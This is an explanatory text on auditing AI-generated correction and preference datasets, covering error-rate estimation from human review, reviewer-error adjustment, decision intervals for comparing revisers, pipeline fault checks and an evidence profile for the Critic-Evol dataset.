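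Corrections that reviewers can't settle stay in the count as "uncertain", and those that nobody has examined stay as "unreviewed". It is easy to mislabel unreviewed corrections as "wrong". Nafis found 79 such labels in the set of RepairLLaMA patches that Williams and colleagues used to compare filters. Once annotators had a correct patch for a bug, they labelled some of the other patches for that bug as overfitting without reviewing them. When Nafis treated those 79 labels as unknown, the winner was uncertain in all ten comparisons between filters.

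### Estimating the wrong share from 400 reviews

Suppose reviewers examine 400 accepted corrections, drawn at random from a dataset of 10,000. They judge 60 wrong, 280 right and 60 uncertain. The share of wrong corrections in the sample is then between 15% (60/400), if all the uncertain ones are right, and 30% (120/400), if they are all wrong. Dropping the uncertain ones would give about 18% (60/340), but this assumes that they are wrong as often as the others.

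A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. For an observed share $x$ among $n$ reviewed items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$
1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}} .
$$

The square root estimates how much the share varies from sample to sample, and in about 95% of samples the share falls within 1.96 times that amount of the true value. The margin is 3.5 points at 15% and 4.5 points at 30%, so the full range runs from about 11.5% to 34.5%. Reviewing 1,600 corrections would halve the margins, but the gap between 15% and 30% would remain if 15% of the verdicts were still uncertain. Clearer instructions, better source material or a specialist reviewer would do more to narrow that gap.

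Reviewers also make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $s$ be the share of wrong items that reviewers catch, $c$ the share of right items that they clear, and $w$ the true wrong share. The share of items they mark wrong is then

$$
x = ws + (1-w)(1-c).
$$

The first term counts wrong items that reviewers catch, and the second counts right items that they mark wrong by mistake. Solving for $w$ gives

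$$
w = \frac{x + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.
$$

If reviewers catch 80% of wrong items and clear 95% of right ones, the estimated error rate falls from 15% to (0.15 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. That is about 53 of the 400 corrections. Reviewers catch 43 of these and miss 11 (rounded), and they also mark 17 right corrections as wrong. The adjustment is small because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

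The builder estimates $s$ and $c$ from the items with known answers hidden among the others. If there are $m_w$ known-wrong and $m_r$ known-right items, the margin of error for the adjusted share is approximately

$$
\frac{1.96}{s+c-1}\,\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n} + \frac{w^2 s(1-s)}{m_w} + \frac{(1-w)^2 c(1-c)}{m_r}} .
$$

The three terms under the root represent chance variation in the main sample, in the estimate of $s$ and in the estimate of $c$. This version omits the published interval's adjustments for small samples.

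| Known-wrong items | Known-right items | Margin around 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12 points |
| 100 | 100 | 6.9 points |
| 44 | 156 | 6.5 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.7 points |

With only 20 items of each kind, the adjusted share could range from about 1% to 26%. Known-right items help more in this example because most of the corrections are right, so a small error in $c$ affects many of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten items of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

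The 13% figure also treats an "uncertain" verdict as a failure to mark the item wrong, which is reasonable only if the known items are as ambiguous as the real ones. They are probably clearer, because someone has already settled them. It is safer to adjust only the definite verdicts. With 60 "wrong" verdicts out of 340 definite ones, the formula gives about 57 wrong corrections. Counting either none or all of the 60 uncertain corrections as wrong then gives a range of 14% to 29%. In this example, the uncertain cases affect the estimate much more than the reviewers' mistakes do.

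### When the adjustment is unreliable

The denominator $s+c-1$, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who marks correct and incorrect items as wrong at the same rate. An error of one percentage point in the share marked wrong moves the estimate by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that J can also depend on which model wrote the answers being judged. Gemma 4 31B judged exam answers from two smaller models. Its J was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models in maths, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. When Fiedler adjusted both models' biology scores using the judge's rates on one model's answers, an estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A builder who compares two revisers therefore needs known-right and known-wrong corrections from each.

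The formula can also give a negative estimate of the share of wrong corrections, which is impossible. This happens, for example, if reviewers mark 5% of right corrections as wrong but mark only 3% of the whole sample as wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points, and sets negative estimates to zero. It also calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comparisons within one paper are likely to resemble each other. A dataset with several corrections per prompt needs the same method, with whole prompts resampled instead of papers.

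If a judge model has scored the whole dataset, the builder can combine its verdicts with human verdicts on the sample:

$$
w \approx w_{\text{human, sample}} + \lambda\,(w_{\text{judge, all}} - w_{\text{judge, sample}}).
$$

$\lambda$ controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people mark 15% of the sample as wrong, while the judge marks 12% of the sample and 14% of the whole dataset as wrong. By the judge's figures, the sample has a slightly lower error rate than the whole dataset, so with $\lambda$ at 0.8 the estimate rises to 16.6%. In Fiedler's simulations, this kind of estimate was much more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was weak. It still assumes that the human verdicts are correct.

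### Auditing the discarded corrections

Reviewing only accepted corrections can't show how many good ones the pipeline rejected. Suppose it also discarded 4,000 corrections, and reviewers find that 30 of a random 100 were right. Taking their verdicts at face value, and counting uncertain corrections as right, the whole set looks like this:

| | Accepted | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,500 | 1,200 |
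| Wrong | 1,500 | 2,800 |

The pipeline accepted 1,500 of 4,300 wrong corrections, a false-acceptance rate of 35%, and rejected 1,200 of 9,700 right ones, a false-rejection rate of 12%. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many wrong corrections got through. A builder should report both error rates, which measure the check, along with the share of wrong corrections in the finished dataset, which was 15% here.

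These rates are more useful when the builder breaks them down by difficulty. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Wrong patches were spread more evenly, at 19–36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty. When no correction for a prompt has ever passed, the cause may be a faulty check rather than a hard prompt.

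A builder who doesn't review discarded corrections can still report how many there were and why they were discarded. *TOUMAII* (2026) does this for a dataset of preference pairs about using software tools. Its cleaning rules kept about 4.5 million of roughly 9.6 million candidate pairs, or 46.8%, and a table lists how many pairs each rule removed. One rule dropped responses with free-text values of more than 30 words because the researchers couldn't reliably tell when two such values meant the same thing. Readers can see from this that the dataset underrepresents long text, but they can't see how many good pairs the rule removed.

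Losing a good correction matters more when the same prompt has no other good one. Wu and colleagues describe a study of how often the first-choice patches from ten repair tools were correct. Filtering with PATCH-SIM lowered the total number of correct first choices from 176 to 127, while a newer filter, PRISM, raised it to 185. The equivalent measure for correction data is the number of prompts that lost their only good correction.

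### Comparing revisers when some verdicts are missing

Uncertain and unreviewed corrections also make it harder to tell which of two revisers is better. Nafis studied the same problem in comparisons of repair techniques, where each technique picks one patch per bug. Some verdicts on these patches are missing, so Nafis calculates the lowest and highest differences between two techniques' success rates that the missing verdicts would allow, and calls this range the *decision interval*. If the whole interval is above or below zero, the comparison is decided. Otherwise, it is open.

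The paper illustrates the method with two techniques and four bugs:

| Bug | Technique A's patch | Technique B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 3 | Unknown (*a*) | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unknown (*b*) |

Let $a$ be 1 if the unknown patch for bug 3 is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define $b$ in the same way for bug 4. Bug 2 affects both scores equally, so the difference in success rates is

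$$
A - B = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}.
$$

The difference between the two techniques can be anything from 0 (if only $b$ is correct) to 50 percentage points (if only $a$ is), so they might be tied. If a test shows that $b$ is wrong, the difference becomes $(1+a)/4$, which is at least 25 points, so A wins. If a test shows that $a$ is wrong, the difference becomes $(1-b)/4$, which could still be zero, so only a test of $b$ can settle the comparison.

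Without bug 1, the difference is $(a-b)/3$, and no test can settle the comparison. A failing test can show that $a$ or $b$ is wrong, but if both are wrong, the techniques tie. To show that technique A is better, someone must establish that $a$ is correct and $b$ is wrong.

Nafis proves a general version of this result. Give each patch $i$ a weight $d_i$, which is positive if A chose it, negative if B chose it and zero if both did. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one. The difference between the techniques is then

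$$
D = \sum_i d_i\, y_i .
$$

Let $D_0$ be the value of this sum if every unknown patch is wrong, so that only patches already known to be correct contribute to it. When a test refutes an unknown patch, that patch's $y_i$ becomes 0, the value already used to compute $D_0$, so $D_0$ stays the same. The decision interval shrinks as tests refute more patches, but it always contains $D_0$. If $D_0$ is zero, the interval therefore always contains zero, and tests that can only refute patches will never decide the comparison.

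A builder can calculate $D_0$ before running any tests. In Nafis's main study, three rounds of testing took 34.7 hours of computing time and couldn't settle one comparison because its $D_0$ was zero. Re-running copies of the developer's fix took 0.8 hours and settled it, because the re-runs showed that some patches recorded as failing were correct.

Many checks on corrections, such as fact checks, can also show only that a correction is wrong, not that it is right. Suppose two revisers each correct the same 100 prompts, and reviewers have confirmed 60 of each reviser's corrections as right. Another 20 from the first reviser and 10 from the second are unsettled, and the rest are wrong. The first reviser's accuracy could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than the second's to 20 points higher. Because the confirmed totals are equal, more fact-checking can't prove that either reviser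 is better unless someone also confirms some of the unsettled corrections as right.

The interval covers only the prompts in the comparison, so it needs a separate allowance for sampling error. It also assumes the known verdicts are correct, so Nafis counts how many would have to be wrong to reopen a decided comparison. The existing labels were enough to decide 12 of the 16 comparisons in the main study, and reopening any of these would take at least 29 wrong labels. The other four needed extra evidence, and as few as two wrong labels could reopen some of them.

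Requiring one reviser to come out ahead for every possible value of the missing verdicts is a strict standard, and it often leaves the comparison undecided. The patches that most resemble accepted corrections are those that had already passed all their tests. Among these, the existing labels and re-runs decided none of 21 comparisons, and generated tests and human review raised that to 14. A builder whose comparison is still undecided can say which reviser seems better if they state what they assumed about the missing verdicts.

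### Testing the pipeline with known-good answers

Language models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix exactly. If the fix lies entirely within the code the model replaced, such a copy should pass the tests, so a recorded failure indicates a fault in the test setup. Nafis counted these failures in the test results released with RepairLLaMA. On 51 bugs where both models had reproduced the developer's fix, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's.

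Nafis re-ran 80 recorded failures of copies of the fix, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. Most of GPT-4's failures of this kind had originally counted as failures to compile, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Other recorded failures were more reliable. In a random sample from the most affected models, 147 of the 152 with a clear result failed again.

A fault like this can make one reviser look worse than another that is equally accurate. Suppose two revisers are each right 80% of the time. If the pipeline accepts no wrong corrections but rejects 30% of the first reviser's right answers and 3% of the second's, their apparent success rates will be 56% and 78%.

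The builder looks for this problem in preference data by sending known-good answers through the whole pipeline and counting the rejections. These answers should be in each reviser's usual format, including any headings or opening remarks, because a script may extract text correctly from one format but not another. The builder then reads every rejected answer to see whether the fault lies in the extraction, the check or the answer. If the pipeline accepts all of 150 known-good answers, its true rejection rate for answers like these is probably below 2%.

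An easy first test for questions with short answers is to search the discarded corrections for any that exactly match the reference answer. Every match is either a pipeline error or a sign that the reference is wrong.

Exact copies of the expected answer test only whether the pipeline accepts that answer. The builder should also include good answers that are worded differently, and answers known to be wrong, which would reveal a pipeline that accepts everything.

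### An evidence profile for Critic-Evol

Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of evidence for any claim that a patch is correct: where the checks came from and who could see them, what behaviour they covered, what supplied the verdict, whether the checks ran properly, and how people settled the labels. The table applies this profile to the 41,595 pairs that Liu and colleagues made with Critic-Evol. In this method, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reviews and revises code written by a smaller Llama model.

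| Part of the profile | Critic-Evol's training pairs |
|---|---|
| Origin and visibility of checks | The critic names a fault in the draft, then revises the code to fix it. The description includes no held-out check. |
| Behaviour covered | The fault that the critic named. Nothing tests whether the rest of the code still works. |
| Source of the verdict | The critic's own judgement. It also writes the revision, and both models belong to the Llama 3 family. |
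| Integrity of execution | The description includes no test runs. A reader would still want to know how many of the critic's replies the pipeline failed to read correctly. |
| How labels were settled | The revision automatically becomes the chosen response. There is no human review of individual pairs and no "uncertain" label. |

The profile shows that the evidence for each label comes from one model's opinion of its own revision, but not that the pairs are bad. Auditing 400 pairs would add evidence to the first, third and last rows, and running tests on the pairs with runnable code would add some to the other two.

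Wu and colleagues advise against adding the profile's five parts into a single score, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. They also don't assume that something didn't happen just because the source doesn't establish it, so the entries for held-out checks and test runs report only what the description includes. They haven't measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way, so it is most useful as a list of questions for the builder to answer.

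The profile leaves out how much work checking takes and how many good candidates are lost, both of which Wu and colleagues ask for elsewhere in their reporting rules. At the rate of the developers in Liu and colleagues' study, three people could review 400 Critic-Evol pairs in 156 person-hours. Reviewing all 41,595 would take about 16,200 person-hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person.

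It is easier to judge whether checking is worth the time and effort when the builder reports what each stage added. In Wang and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench patches, for example, PatchDiff flagged 215 patches that had passed the wider developer tests. For each stage of checking a correction dataset, a builder can likewise report how many corrections it flagged that had passed the earlier stages, how many new errors reviewers confirmed, how many good corrections it rejected and how many hours it took.

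Critic-Evol rejects almost no revisions after writing them, so it loses few good ones. But the critic may have missed faults in some drafts it left unrevised. Those drafts never became pairs, so an audit of the finished dataset wouldn't cover them. To learn how often the critic misses faults, the builder would have to sample the unrevised drafts too.
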